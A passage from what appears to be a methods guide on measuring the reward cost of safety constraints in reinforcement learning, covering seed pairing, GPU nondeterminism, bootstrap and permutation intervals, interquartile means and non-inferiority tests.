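This finding limits how much pairing by seed can help in such a setup. An arm's self-correlation is the correlation between two of its runs with the same seed. If the remaining noise is independent from run to run, the correlation between two arms cannot exceed the square root of the product of their self-correlations. For example, if the self-correlations are 0.1 and 0.4, the correlation between the arms is at most 0.2, no matter how mild the safety mechanism is.

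The ceiling varies with the software and the task. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (Morin and Willetts, 2020), an older test on image classifiers, found that accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.020 across runs with fixed seeds and 0.027 across runs with different seeds. The GPU therefore accounted for about 55% of the variance. If the effects of seed and GPU add, the self-correlation was about 0.45. In *GzDRL*, the same-seed PPO runs coincided, so their self-correlation was 1.

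Even a self-correlation of 1 would not guarantee a strong correlation between different arms. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026) compared five learners on two small tasks, using the same 50 seeds for each learner. They paired runs by seed and resampled the differences to get intervals. They don't report the correlations, but the published intervals allow a rough estimate. In their traffic-light task, two versions of their method each had a final return with a 95% interval of about ±0.3. If the runs were unrelated, the interval for the difference would be about ±0.42, and the published one is ±0.4. Rounding to one decimal leaves room for a modest correlation, but pairing evidently narrowed the interval little. The learners were simple, storing their values in a table, and both runs in each pair started from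 the same state of the random number generator.

None of these studies measures the correlation between the results of an agent with a safety limit and those of the same agent without one. Sharma's figures come from one simulator and one intervention, and his lowest correlation, 0.68, has a rough 95% interval of 0.36 to 0.86. An experimenter in safe reinforcement learning has no good reason to assume a correlation of either 0.9 or zero.

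### How matched runs drift apart

Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change a sum. In the single precision that neural networks commonly use, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right and 1 if it subtracts the large numbers first. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary from run to run. The resulting differences are tiny, but one of them may eventually change which action the agent takes, and from then on the two runs gather different data.

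Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) call this the cascading effect in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They wrote a version of DQN that produced identical network weights every time, by using deterministic GPU calculations and giving exploration, the sampling of stored experience and the environment their own seeded random number generators. They then varied one source of randomness at a time while agents learned the Atari game Breakout, and found that single sources were enough to change performance substantially. Even the deterministic program could give different results on another type of GPU or with another software version, so both runs in a pair should use the same machine type and software.

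The timing of a disturbance also matters. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained a network up to a chosen point, copied it, changed the copy slightly and trained both on the same data in the same order. Changing a single weight early in training reliably sent the two networks to different solutions, but the same change later did not. Networks already trained on another task were far more stable than networks that started from random weights, though they too diverged when the changes were large enough.

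Their networks learned from fixed datasets and finished with similar performance, so different weights need not mean different scores.

Adding a safety mechanism disturbs training much more than changing one weight does, and often does so early. In the CRAX version of PPO-Lag, the multiplier starts at zero, so a perfectly matched pair would train identically until the constrained agent first exceeds the limit. The multiplier then rises, and the next update can change every weight in the policy. With a shield, the runs diverge the first time it replaces an action. With CPO and a PPO baseline, they diverge at the first update because the two algorithms compute their updates differently.

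Paired runs can also become mismatched by accident. A constrained agent often has an additional network that predicts constraint cost. If that network's starting weights come from the same random number generator as the environment's hazards, all later draws shift, and the two runs have different hazards from the first episode despite having the same seed. Using separate generators for the weights and the environment prevents this.

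A deterministic pair can also show where two arms begin to differ. On Humanoid Height, PPO stayed below the limit, yet its average return was almost twice PPO-Lag's. With everything else matched, the two runs should be identical while the multiplier is zero. If they diverge before then, the programs differ in some other way, whereas divergence starting at the multiplier's first increase would suggest that the multiplier is responsible.

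### What the arms can share

The next table lists the kinds of sharing from the weakest expected effect to the strongest. The order is a judgement based on how each kind works, and it can change from task to task.

| Shared between partners | What it matches | What limits the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Seed number | Random draws that both programs make in the same order | One extra draw shifts all the later ones |
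| Initial weights | The untrained policy | Training may soon erase the starting point |
| Environment layouts | Hazards, goals and starting positions during training | The agents act differently in the same layout |
| Evaluation episodes | The luck of the final test | Only evaluation noise cancels |
| A common checkpoint | Everything the agent learned before the split | The experiment answers a different question |

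A seed number has meaning only within its own program, so run 3 in OmniSafe and run 3 in Stable-Baselines3 probably have nothing in common except the number. Pairing them by number is still valid, but it reduces the degrees of freedom with no benefit.

Sharing layouts works best if the program ties each random draw to the event it decides. On Point Goal, a new goal appears whenever the robot reaches the old one. If all the goals come from a single stream of random numbers, a faster robot draws more numbers in its first episode, so its second episode no longer matches its partner's. The program should instead compute each goal's position from the pair's seed, the episode number and the goal's number within the episode.

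*OSCC* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to Leduc poker, a simplified card game. They compared betting with checking from the same deal, played each game to the end, and gave matching chance events the same random number. Each branch drew its own random numbers for the players' later actions. Over 100,000 pairs, the variance of the difference fell from 41.1 to 18.1, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.55. In a separate test, sharing only the deal gave a variance of 32.8, and sharing only the later chance events gave 25.4.

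Hu and colleagues also used the paired games to train agents, with mixed results. In one test with three seeds, agents trained on independent games were slightly harder to exploit on every seed. In another with five seeds, agents trained on paired games were clearly harder to exploit. A more precise comparison of two actions doesn't necessarily produce a better agent, but precision is the goal when measuring a performance cost.

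Evaluation episodes are the safest thing to share, because the trained policies no longer change. Evaluation then resembles ordinary simulation, where common random numbers have worked well. In *Simulation Strategies for an Efficient Local Search to solve Stochastic Scheduling Problems* (2026), a search program compared schedules for machines and for electric vehicles under random conditions. The two methods that did not use common random numbers took longer and found worse schedules.

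The possible gain from sharing evaluation episodes is limited by how much of the variance comes from evaluation. With a standard deviation of 4 between runs and 8 between episodes, ten evaluation episodes per agent add 6.4 to a variance of 16. If sharing the episodes cancelled all of that added noise, the correlation between paired scores would be 6.4/22.4, or 0.29. With 100 episodes per agent, it would be at most 0.04. Running more evaluation episodes therefore reduces the noise nearly as much as sharing them does.

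Corazza and colleagues used the same 50 fixed evaluation seeds for every pair. If episodes shared across all pairs happen to suit the constrained agents, they shift every difference in the same direction. The spread of the differences does not reflect this shift, so the interval describes performance only on those episodes. Giving each pair its own set of episodes, shared by its two agents, keeps most of the benefit of pairing and lets the interval include the uncertainty from the choice of episodes.

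### Branching from a common checkpoint

The experimenter can match the runs more closely by training an unconstrained agent for part of the run, saving a checkpoint, and training two copies from there, one with the safety mechanism and one without. Each copy needs the network's weights, the optimiser's internal state and any stored experience, including the safety signal.

Suppose differences between checkpoints contribute a standard deviation of 4 to the final return, and training after the split contributes 3 independently in each copy. The correlation is then 16/(16 + 9) = 0.64, so an experiment that would need 100 unrelated runs per arm needs only 36 pairs. Branching halfway through training also saves computing time, because each pair takes as much computation as one and a half full runs instead of two. The results of Kwok and colleagues suggest that later splits should give closer matches,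 although their networks were not reinforcement learning agents.

However, branching measures the performance cost of adding the mechanism to a partly trained agent, whereas the usual comparison measures the cost of training with it from the start. These costs can differ a lot. Tomilin and colleagues found that, on the hardest level of Walker Pathway, agents trained without a limit for the first half of training made better use of the permitted constraint cost than agents constrained throughout. Branching suits a team that plans to add a limit to an existing agent, but a team whose agent must be safe from its first step learns little from it, because the shared first half contains the unsafe behaviour the agent has to avoid.

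Every pair also needs its own checkpoint, because pairs from a single checkpoint measure the performance cost for only one partly trained agent. Suppose the true performance cost varies between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 2, and each copy again adds noise with a standard deviation of 3. Ten pairs from ten checkpoints give a standard error of √((4 + 18)/10) = 1.5. Ten pairs from one checkpoint give √(4 + 18/10) = 2.4, but a standard error calculated from the spread among those pairs would be only about 1.3, because that spread doesn't include the variation between checkpoints.

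### Planning and analysing pairs

Pairing is worth doing by default where it adds no overhead, which usually means using separate random number generators and giving both partners the same initial weights, layouts and evaluation episodes. Forcing GPU calculations to be deterministic is less clearly worthwhile because it can slow training. One check that needs little computing time is to train the same arm twice with each of several seeds. If the two runs' results barely correlate across seeds, seed matching cannot help much, and the computing time is better used for more runs.

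The correlation from a small pilot is too uncertain for planning. If five pairs show a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about −0.68 to 0.96, and with ten pairs it still runs from −0.19 to 0.86. A cautious experimenter plans for a correlation near zero and treats any gain from pairing as extra precision.

The experimenter should also choose the analysis before seeing the results. With five pairs of unrelated runs, the correlation in the data exceeds 0.31 by chance about 30% of the time, which makes the paired interval narrower than the unpaired one. Someone who computes both intervals and reports the narrower one will therefore miss the true performance cost more often than the stated 5%. If the arms shared randomness, the analysis should keep the runs paired, whether it uses a t interval, a bootstrap or random sign flips. Ignoring the pairing makes the interval too wide if the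 correlation is positive and too narrow if it is negative. A pair should stay in the data even if one of its runs fails to learn.

Reports should give the correlation along with the number of pairs and both standard deviations. Pairing leaves the spread within each arm unchanged, so a reader can estimate what unrelated runs would have given by setting ρ to zero in the variance formula. *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* repeats a textbook warning that only a second experiment without common random numbers can show how much they helped, which is too pessimistic here. For the five pairs above, a full report would read: performance cost 1.8, 95% paired t interval 0.8 to 2.8, five pairs, standard deviations 4.5 and 5.1, correlation 0.99.

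Pairing runs doesn't make the safety check more precise, even when returns are highly correlated. The check compares the constrained agents' mean constraint cost with the limit, so there is no second arm to subtract. If constraint cost has a standard deviation of 8 between runs, ten pairs give a 95% interval of ±5.7 around that mean, even when they are enough to detect a 2-point performance cost.

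## Computing the interval on one task and over many

An interval for a performance cost should show how much the estimate would change if someone trained new agents. In the earlier example of three agents with average returns of 18, 22 and 26, the t interval was 22 ± 9.9. If each agent had played 1,000 episodes, with a standard deviation of 8 between episodes, treating the 3,000 episodes as independent would give 22 ± 0.3. That interval describes those three agents precisely, but only the t interval applies to the next agent trained with the same method.

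### Episodes or training runs

Treating episodes as independent can make two groups of agents trained with the same method appear to differ significantly. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained agents in the driving simulator MetaDrive using PPO-Lag, with and without a small reward bonus from a pretrained model that scores images of the road against written descriptions of safe driving. They call an episode a catastrophe if its constraint cost exceeds 100, four times the limit. On the hardest setting, ten agents trained with the bonus had catastrophes in 19.4% of 500 episodes, and five more agents trained the same way had catastrophes in 27.6% of 250 episodes. A test that treats every episode as independent gives p = 0.014 for this difference. Tetteh and Fleming compared the agents' individual rates instead and got p = 0.29.

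The paper resamples episodes to compute intervals for the return and constraint cost of a single run, and resamples training seeds to compute intervals for the difference between methods. Both choices are right, because a team about to deploy one particular agent needs to know how it will behave in new episodes, whereas a comparison of methods has to account for how results would vary if new agents were trained.

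In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) trained ten agents with each method, evaluated each agent over 1,000 episodes, and reported safety both over all episodes and across agents. On a lane-keeping task, SAC with a Lagrange multiplier was safe in 30.0% of all episodes. Treating the 10,000 episodes as independent would give an interval of 29.1% to 30.9%. The interquartile mean of the ten agents' safety rates was 16.7%, with a 95% interval from 0% to 66.7%. These figures fit three agents that were safe in every episode and seven that were safe in none, so the experiment provides about ten observations of the method.

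Even when the right unit is resampled, the interval covers only the variation that the resampling reproduces. In *Seeing Before Colliding*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) found that their method cut the catastrophe rate on the medium MetaDrive setting from 41% to 26%, with an interval of −26 to −5 points for the change. Their later paper used newly trained agents, more evaluation episodes, fixed traffic and a fresh simulator for every episode. This time the method raised the rate by 2.0 points, with an interval of −8.8 to 14.0. So much changed between the experiments that nobody can tell what removed the effect, and resampling the first results could not have predicted its disappearance.

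### The t interval for one task

For matched pairs, the experimenter computes the usual t interval from the n differences, with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For unmatched runs, the standard t-test assumes that both arms have the same variance. Welch's version drops that assumption. With n runs in each arm, let a = s1²/n and b = s0²/n. The standard error is √(a + b), and the degrees of freedom are

(a + b)² ÷ [(a² + b²)/(n − 1)].

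When both arms have the same number of runs, the two versions have the same standard error, but Welch's multiplier is larger if one arm varies more than the other. Welch's version is the better default for safety comparisons because a safety mechanism can easily change how much agents vary.

As a worked example, take the catastrophe rate, instead of the return, in the hardest MetaDrive setting. The rates of the ten PPO-Lag agents ranged from 14% to 60%, with a standard deviation of 12.9 points. With the bonus, they ranged from 6% to 40%, with a standard deviation of 9.4 points. Welch's formula gives a = 8.8 and b = 16.6, so the standard error is 5.04. With about 16.5 degrees of freedom, the multiplier is 2.12. The next table compares the resulting interval with three others for the same 1,000 episodes.

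| Analysis | Change in catastrophe rate, 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|
| 500 independent episodes per arm | −17.6 to −6.8 |
| Percentile bootstrap over seeds, as published | −21.8 to −3.2 |
| Welch's t, ten agents per arm | −22.9 to −1.5 |
| Paired t, ten pairs matched by seed | −25.1 to 0.7 |

The estimate is −12.2 points in every row. The paired interval is the widest because the partners' rates had a correlation of −0.29. With ten pairs, a correlation of that size can easily arise by chance. The experimenters could have ruled out a change of zero only if they had planned an unpaired analysis. The data point towards fewer catastrophes, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the first two rows.

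Agarwal and colleagues recommend computing an interval for the difference between the two arms, because the common shortcut of checking whether the arms' separate intervals overlap misses real differences. If both means have the same standard error, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the means are 3.9 standard errors apart, but the interval for the difference already excludes zero at 2.8.

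### Permutation and sign-flip tests

If a safety mechanism has no effect, the labels "with" and "without" are interchangeable, and a permutation test uses this fact. The experimenter pools the runs from both arms, divides them into two groups in every possible way, and computes the difference in means each time. The p-value is the share of divisions that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. For matched pairs, a sign-flip test tries every combination of signs on the paired differences and computes the p-value in the same way.

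With few runs, the number of arrangements limits how small the p-value can be. Six runs can form two groups of three in 20 ways, so the smallest one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. Five pairs have 2^5 = 32 combinations of signs, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625.

| Runs per arm | Smallest two-sided p, unmatched runs | Smallest two-sided p, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
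| 4 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.002 |

All five pairs behind the paired t interval of 0.8 to 2.8 showed a loss, but a sign-flip test on five pairs can't give a p-value below 0.0625. The t-test gives a smaller one because it assumes that the differences are normally distributed, which five values are too few to confirm. A sign-flip test needs at least six pairs to reach significance at the 5% level. On the ten MetaDrive pairs, it gives a p-value of 70/1,024, or 0.068, which is consistent with a paired interval that just includes zero.

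Tetteh and Fleming report the smallest attainable p-value beside their results. In one comparison, of five runs with three, the p-value was 1/56, the smallest possible. In another, of three runs with three, it was 0.30. The smallest possible p-value in that comparison was 0.05, which required complete separation of the two groups, so the test could provide very little evidence either way.

Both tests can also produce an interval for the performance cost. The experimenter subtracts a trial cost from the differences, repeats the test and keeps every trial value that the test does not reject. With five pairs, this gives no finite 95% interval, because neither test can reject any trial value at the 5% level. The range from the smallest difference to the largest is a 93.75% interval, which for the five pairs above is 1 to 3.

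These tests assume more than equal means. Under the null hypothesis, the permutation test assumes that returns have the same distribution with and without the mechanism, and the sign-flip test assumes that the differences are symmetric around zero. A mechanism that prevents rare failures but slightly lowers every other return could violate both assumptions without changing the mean.

### Why the bootstrap is too narrow with few runs

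The percentile bootstrap makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The experimenter draws n values with replacement from the n differences and records their mean. After thousands of repetitions, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recorded means form the 95% interval. For unmatched runs, the experimenter resamples each arm separately and records the difference between the two means.

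With three pairs, the 95% bootstrap interval runs from the smallest difference to the largest. All three draws pick the smallest difference in 1 of 27 resamples, or 3.7% of the time, which is more than the 2.5% that the interval cuts off at each end. The same is true of the largest difference. If the differences are symmetric around the true performance cost, all three fall on the same side of it a quarter of the time. The interval then misses the true value, so its coverage is 75% instead of 95%.

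With more pairs, the interval is still too narrow, for two reasons. The bootstrap treats the observed values as the whole population, which shrinks the standard error by a factor of √((n − 1)/n). It also extends the interval by about 1.96 of these reduced standard errors, whereas the t interval uses a larger multiplier. For normally distributed differences, the approximate results are:

| Pairs | Bootstrap width as a share of the t interval's | Coverage of the bootstrap interval |
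|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 75% |
| 5 | 63% | 85% |
| 10 | 82% | 90% |
| 20 | 91% | 93% |
| 30 | 94% | 94% |

For the five pairs above, the bootstrap interval is 1.2 to 2.4, slightly more than half as wide as the t interval.

Unmatched runs have the same problem. If every run in one arm beats every run in the other, no resample can reverse the order, so the bootstrap interval always excludes zero. With three runs per arm, such a separation occurs by chance 10% of the time, which is already twice the intended error rate.

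For example, in the easiest MetaDrive setting, three PPO-Lag agents had catastrophe rates of 10%, 12% and 20%, and three agents with the bonus had rates of 20%, 28% and 50%. The published bootstrap interval for the increase is 5.3 to 35.3 points, but Welch's interval for the same six numbers is about −16 to 53. A permutation test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.20, because the tie at 20% makes four of the 20 divisions as extreme as the observed one. Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that an exact test could not reach significance with so few agents, but still call the result an important adverse one. That is reasonable, since a possible increase in catastrophes deserves more runs even when three per arm can't confirm it.

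### False positives in simulated comparisons

Colas and colleagues measured each test's false-positive rate, which is how often it finds a difference when there is none. They simulated bell-shaped, skewed and two-peaked returns, and also drew from 192 real runs each of SAC and TD3, another standard algorithm, on Half-Cheetah. The bootstrap produced far too many false positives unless each arm had more than about 40 runs, and Colas and colleagues advise against using it with fewer than 50. The t-test and Welch's test performed best, and Welch's test was always slightly better than the ordinary t-test. Their false-positive rate rose to about 10% when one distribution was skewed, however many runs there were. When the shape of the returns is in doubt, Colas and colleagues recommend testing at the 1% level to keep the actual false-positive rate below 5%. With five pairs, the equivalent 99% interval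 is about two thirds wider than the 95% interval.

In the same simulations, with three runs per arm and a true difference of one standard deviation, the bootstrap detected the difference 41% of the time, compared with 16% for the t-test and 12% for Welch's test. The bootstrap's rate is higher because its intervals are too narrow, not because it is more sensitive, so it also reports differences when there are none.

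Colas and colleagues also warn against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs per arm, but this advice may reflect how they programmed the test. An exact two-sided permutation test cannot reach significance at the 5% level with two or three runs per arm. When the true difference was half a standard deviation, their version reached it 30% of the time with two runs and 12% with three. Their program probably did not count the observed arrangement, which allows a p-value of zero.

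Experimenters often use the Mann-Whitney test when returns are far from normal. It ranks all the runs together and compares the ranks of the two arms. In the simulations, it gave many false positives when one arm was skewed and the other symmetric, and more runs made this worse. In the earlier example, an agent earns 100 in 95% of runs and −100 in the rest. If its constrained counterpart always earns the same mean, 90, the performance cost is zero. But the unconstrained agent still ranks higher in 95% of comparisons, so with enough runs the test will show a highly significant loss, because the distributions differ even though their means are equal.

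### The stratified bootstrap over many tasks

Most benchmarks have several tasks, and combining them gives a more precise estimate of the average performance cost. The returns first need a common scale. The stratified bootstrap that Agarwal and colleagues recommend then works as follows for two unmatched arms:

1. For each task and each arm, draw as many runs with replacement as there are in the data, using only runs from that task and arm.
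2. Compute the summary, for example the mean over all tasks of the difference between the arms.
3. Repeat the first two steps many times. Agarwal and colleagues use 50,000 repetitions for summary scores.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results.

Resampling within each task keeps the mix of tasks constant. Otherwise, one resample might contain mostly easy tasks and another mostly hard ones, and the interval would include variation that no repeat of the experiment could produce.

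If the runs are matched, step 1 draws whole pairs with replacement. For a task with five pairs, it draws five. Drawing the two arms separately would break up the pairs and lose any precision gained by matching. If the score is a percentage of the unconstrained return, step 2 should also recalculate that return from the resampled runs, because it is an estimate too.

Agarwal and colleagues checked the coverage of this method on the 26 games of Atari 100k. They trained the algorithm DER 200 times on each game and treated the score over all 200 runs as the true score. They then drew 10,000 smaller sets of runs and counted how often the resulting intervals contained it. Coverage was good with about ten or more runs per game, for both the median and the IQM, but with three runs the intervals were too narrow. Three bootstrap methods more elaborate than simple percentiles, including one that corrects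 for bias and skew, did no better. For the mean score on a single game, coverage was often below 95% even with 30 runs. They conclude that a single task needs at least 20 to 30 runs, compared with 5 to 10 for a summary over many tasks.

The way the bootstrap is calculated explains most of this pattern. Averaging over many tasks gives a much better estimate of the overall spread, so the t multiplier falls towards 1.96. But adding tasks does not remove the shrinkage by √((n − 1)/n), which depends only on n, the number of runs per task. With many similar tasks, the coverage for a mean is about 89% with three runs per task, 92% with five and 94% with ten. Multiplying the distance from the estimate to each limit by √(n/(n − 1)), which is 1.22 for three runs and 1.12 for five, corrects the shrinkage.

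A safety benchmark with eight tasks may do worse than Atari 100k with 26, especially if one task is much noisier than the rest. For the mean, the experimenter can avoid the bootstrap altogether. With M tasks and n pairs on each, the standard error of the average performance cost is

(1/M) × √(Σ s²/n),

where the sum runs over the tasks and s is the standard deviation of the paired differences on each task. With eight equally noisy tasks and five pairs on each, there are 32 degrees of freedom, and the multiplier is 2.04. If the standard deviation is 42 points on one task and 7 on the other seven, that one task supplies 84% of the variance. The degrees of freedom then fall to about 5.7, and the multiplier rises to 2.48. Most of the uncertainty comes from a single task with five pairs, so a plain bootstrap interval would have nearly the same poor coverage as it has for a single task.

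### The tasks stay fixed

Both methods treat the tasks as fixed, so the interval shows how the average might change if the experimenter trained new agents on the same tasks. It doesn't show what would happen on a ninth task.

Suppose a mechanism causes no loss on six tasks and a 50% loss on two, and the paired differences on each task have a standard deviation of 5 points. The mean loss is 12.5%. With five pairs per task, the interval for the mean over these eight tasks is 10.9% to 14.1%. If the eight tasks were a random sample from a larger collection, the interval for that collection's mean loss would be about −7% to 32%. The first interval is narrower because it leaves out the differences between tasks, which are by far the largest source of variation here.

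An experimenter can include differences between tasks in the interval by resampling the tasks as well as the runs. Agarwal and colleagues suggest this when there are only one or two runs per task, and on 55 Atari games it gave much wider intervals than resampling the runs alone. However, benchmark tasks are not a random sample of the situations a deployed agent will meet. Resampling them shows how much the average depends on the choice of tasks, but it cannot predict the loss in a new application.

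### Other ways to summarise many tasks

The interquartile mean (IQM) pools the scores of all runs on all tasks, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With five runs on each of eight tasks, it averages the middle 20 of the 40 scores. Agarwal and colleagues propose it as a compromise between the mean, which one extreme task can dominate, and the median, which ignores how large most scores are. An algorithm can score zero on nearly half the tasks without changing its median, but its IQM would fall sharply. The IQM also has much less bias than the median. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median differed by 0.05 between experiments with 3 and 100 runs, while the expected IQM differed by only 0.006.

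A performance profile shows the whole distribution of scores. For each threshold τ, it gives the share of runs that score above τ, averaged over the tasks. With M tasks and n runs per task, one extreme run can move the curve by at most 1/(M × n), or 2.5 percentage points with 40 runs in total. If all the scores are positive, the area under the curve equals the mean. Two algorithms' profiles often cross, and then the better algorithm depends on the score the user needs. The usual confidence bands hold at each threshold separately, so a 95% band may well miss the true curve somewhere.

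For a performance cost, a profile of the paired losses is often more useful. It plots the fraction of pairs that lose more than each threshold. In the example with eight tasks, ignoring the noise between runs, this fraction is a quarter at every threshold from 0% to just below 50%, and zero from 50% up. The profile makes it easy to see that the loss is large but confined to a minority of pairs.

The probability of improvement is the chance that a run from one arm beats a run from the other on a randomly chosen task. The experimenter compares every run in one arm with every run in the other on each task, scoring a win as 1, a tie as ½ and a loss as 0, then averages the scores within each task and across tasks. If a mechanism changes nothing on six tasks and always loses on two, its probability of improvement is (6 × 0.5 + 2 × 0)/8 = 0.375. The result is the same whether it loses by 1% or 50%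 on those two tasks, because the measure doesn't include the size of a difference. It should therefore accompany an estimate of the performance cost.

Agarwal and colleagues also propose the optimality gap, the average amount by which scores fall short of a target, with no credit for exceeding it. If the target is the unconstrained agent's score, gains on some tasks don't offset losses on others. A mechanism that loses 50% on two tasks and gains 50% on two others has a mean performance cost of zero but an optimality gap of 25%. But noise inflates the gap. If scores are normally distributed and centred on the target with a standard deviation of 10 points, the expected gap is 4 points.

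### Losses that the IQM hides

The IQM was designed for ranking algorithms, and it can fail badly as a measure of performance cost. The mechanism that loses 50% on two of eight tasks gives 30 paired differences of zero and ten of 50%. The IQM drops the highest ten, which are all of the losses, so it is zero while the mean is 12.5%. The stratified bootstrap does not reveal the problem, because every resample also contains exactly ten losses, so the 95% interval for the IQM runs from zero to zero.

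With realistic noise, the IQM is above zero but still doesn't measure the loss. If the differences have a standard deviation of 5 points on every task, the ten large losses again fill the top quarter, which the IQM discards along with the ten lowest values. The other 20 values average about 2.7 points. That figure depends entirely on the noise, and it would be the same if the mechanism lost 90% on the two tasks.

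The same thing happens if a mechanism causes a fifth of the runs to fail on every task, since the failures all fall in the lowest quarter of scores, which the IQM discards. The IQM can also hide unsafe episodes when it is applied to safety rates. In Yun and colleagues' quadrotor experiment, agents trained with a large safety penalty were safe in 99.9% of all episodes, but the IQM of the ten agents' safety rates was 100%.

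The IQM of the paired differences is not the same as the difference between the two arms' IQMs. Suppose the unconstrained agent scores 0.2 on two tasks, 0.6 on four and 1.0 on two, with the same score on a given task in every run. The next table shows what happens if a mechanism halves the score on two of the eight tasks.

| Tasks with halved scores | Mean difference | IQM of the differences | Difference of the IQMs |
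|---|---|---|---|
| The two at 0.2 | 0.025 | 0 | 0 |
| Two of the four at 0.6 | 0.075 | 0 | 0.15 |
| The two at 1.0 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.05 |

The interquartile mean (IQM) of the differences discards the largest losses. The difference of the IQMs discards the lowest and highest scores in each arm, which may come from different tasks, so a loss can count double, less than half or not at all. When a paper gives an IQM for each method, readers may subtract one from the other, but the result is not a typical loss.

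### Choosing what to report

The mean should be the main estimate of the performance cost over a benchmark, because every loss counts towards it in proportion to its size. It should also be used in a non-inferiority test. But one extreme task can dominate it. On level 2 of Point Goal in CRAX, FOCOPS earned 144% more than PPO, largely because PPO had learned so poorly. If a mechanism lost 10% on each of seven tasks and gained 150% on an eighth, the mean would be a gain of 10%, while the IQM of the paired differences would be a loss of 10%. Here the IQM better represents a typical task. It is worth reporting beside the mean when a few extreme values have a large influence, provided the reader can see which values it leaves out.

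A table or plot of every task's mean difference and interval should accompany either summary. Eight tasks are few enough to show in full, and someone with a particular application in mind may care about only one of them. The experimenter should not pick out whichever tasks look significant, because if a mechanism has no effect on any of eight tasks, the chance that at least one of eight independent 95% intervals excludes zero is 34%. The Bonferroni correction, which Colas and colleagues describe for comparisons of several algorithms, divides the 5% error rate by the number of comparisons, so eight 95% intervals become 99.4% intervals. With five pairs per task, the t multiplier rises from 2.8 to about 5.3, which makes each interval almost twice as wide.

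## Testing claims about reward and safety together

A paper may claim that its mechanism makes an agent "safe at no loss of reward". This claim requires separate evidence that the agent stays within the cost limit and that the performance cost is negligible.

The usual evidence for the second part is a test that finds no significant difference in return. Small experiments mostly give that result whether or not there is a loss. With five runs per arm, a t-test misses a loss of one standard deviation 72% of the time. An unpaired analysis of the five pairs from the section on pairing gives an interval of −5.2 to 8.8 for the performance cost, with a mean unconstrained return of 21.6. The interval includes zero, but also a loss of 41%. Treating such a result as proof of no loss also favours careless work, because fewer runs make a significant difference less likely.

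### The non-inferiority test

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the person who says the loss is small. The experimenter first fixes a non-inferiority margin M, the largest performance cost that would still be acceptable. The null hypothesis is that the true performance cost is M or more. The test statistic is

t = (estimated performance cost − M) ÷ standard error,

and the mechanism passes if t is far enough below zero. Equivalently, it passes if the upper end of the confidence interval lies below M. Using a 95% interval gives a false pass at most 2.5% of the time, and using a 90% interval gives one at most 5% of the time.

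For the five matched pairs, the estimated performance cost is 1.8, with a standard error of 0.374 and a 95% interval of 0.76 to 2.84. With four degrees of freedom, t must be below −2.78 to reject the null hypothesis.

| Margin | t | One-sided p | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the unconstrained return (2.16) | −0.96 | 0.20 | Fails |
| 15% of the unconstrained return (3.24) | −3.85 | 0.009 | Passes |

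The interval also lies entirely above zero, so the same data show a loss. The mechanism lowers the return, but by less than 3.24. Describing this result as "no loss of reward" would be wrong.

The table treats 2.16 and 3.24 as fixed, but they are 10% and 15% of an estimate, the mean unconstrained return of 21.6, which has a 95% interval of ±5.6. To test whether the loss is less than 15% of the true unconstrained return, the experimenter should compute the constrained return minus 0.85 times the unconstrained return for each pair and test whether the mean is above zero. For the five pairs, the mean is 1.44 with a standard error of 0.61, so t is 2.36 and p is 0.039. The result is significant at the 5% level but not at the 2.5% level. Fixing the margin in reward units before the experiment avoids the problem.

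The number of runs needed is calculated as it is for detecting a difference, except that the distance between the true loss and the margin replaces Δ. For example, when σ and the margin are both 5 points and the mechanism loses nothing, 16 runs per arm give an 80% chance of passing. If the mechanism loses 2 points, the distance falls to 3 points, and the same chance requires 44 runs per arm.

### Two one-sided tests for equivalence

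A non-inferiority test sets no upper limit on the gain in return. Sometimes the experimenter needs to show that the return changed by less than M in either direction, for example when checking whether a rewritten training program behaves like the original. This requires two one-sided tests. One must reject a performance cost of M or more, and the other must reject a gain of M or more.

Running both tests at the 5% level is the same as checking that the 90% interval lies between −M and M. This procedure needs no correction for testing twice, because the true difference cannot be at both margins at once. For the five pairs, the 90% interval is 1.0 to 2.6, so the two arms are equivalent within ±3.24 but not within ±2.16.

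Corazza and colleagues give good evidence for "no difference" in a study outside safe reinforcement learning. They say that their method, which has to discover a hidden rule of its environment, matches a learner that knows the rule from the start. The paired difference over 50 seeds is −0.1 on both tasks, with an interval of −0.3 to 0.1 on the task with returns near 84 and −0.4 to 0.2 on the one with returns near 64. Both results would pass an equivalence test with a margin of half a point.

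### Setting the margin

The margin should be based on what the reward represents, because nobody can say whether a loss of 2.16 in reward is acceptable without knowing what the agent would fail to do. Tomilin and colleagues plot one episode of Point Goal in which PPO reached 33 goals by driving through hazards. CRPO, which alternates between updates that raise the return and updates that reduce the constraint cost, reached 31 by going around most of the hazards. If each goal represented a delivery, a warehouse operator could say whether losing two in 33 is acceptable, and the experimenter could convert the answer into reward units.

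A margin set as a round percentage of the trained agent's reward can be far too generous. Suppose a random policy earns 18 on a task where the trained agent earns 21.6. Training has added only 3.6, so with a 15% margin, or 3.24, a safety mechanism could remove 90% of that gain and still pass. The margin should be a fraction of the improvement over a random policy, or over whatever simple controller the agent replaces.

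The baseline has to stay fixed too. If each new version of an agent may lose up to 10% of the previous version's return, five versions in a row can pass while the return falls by a total of 41%.

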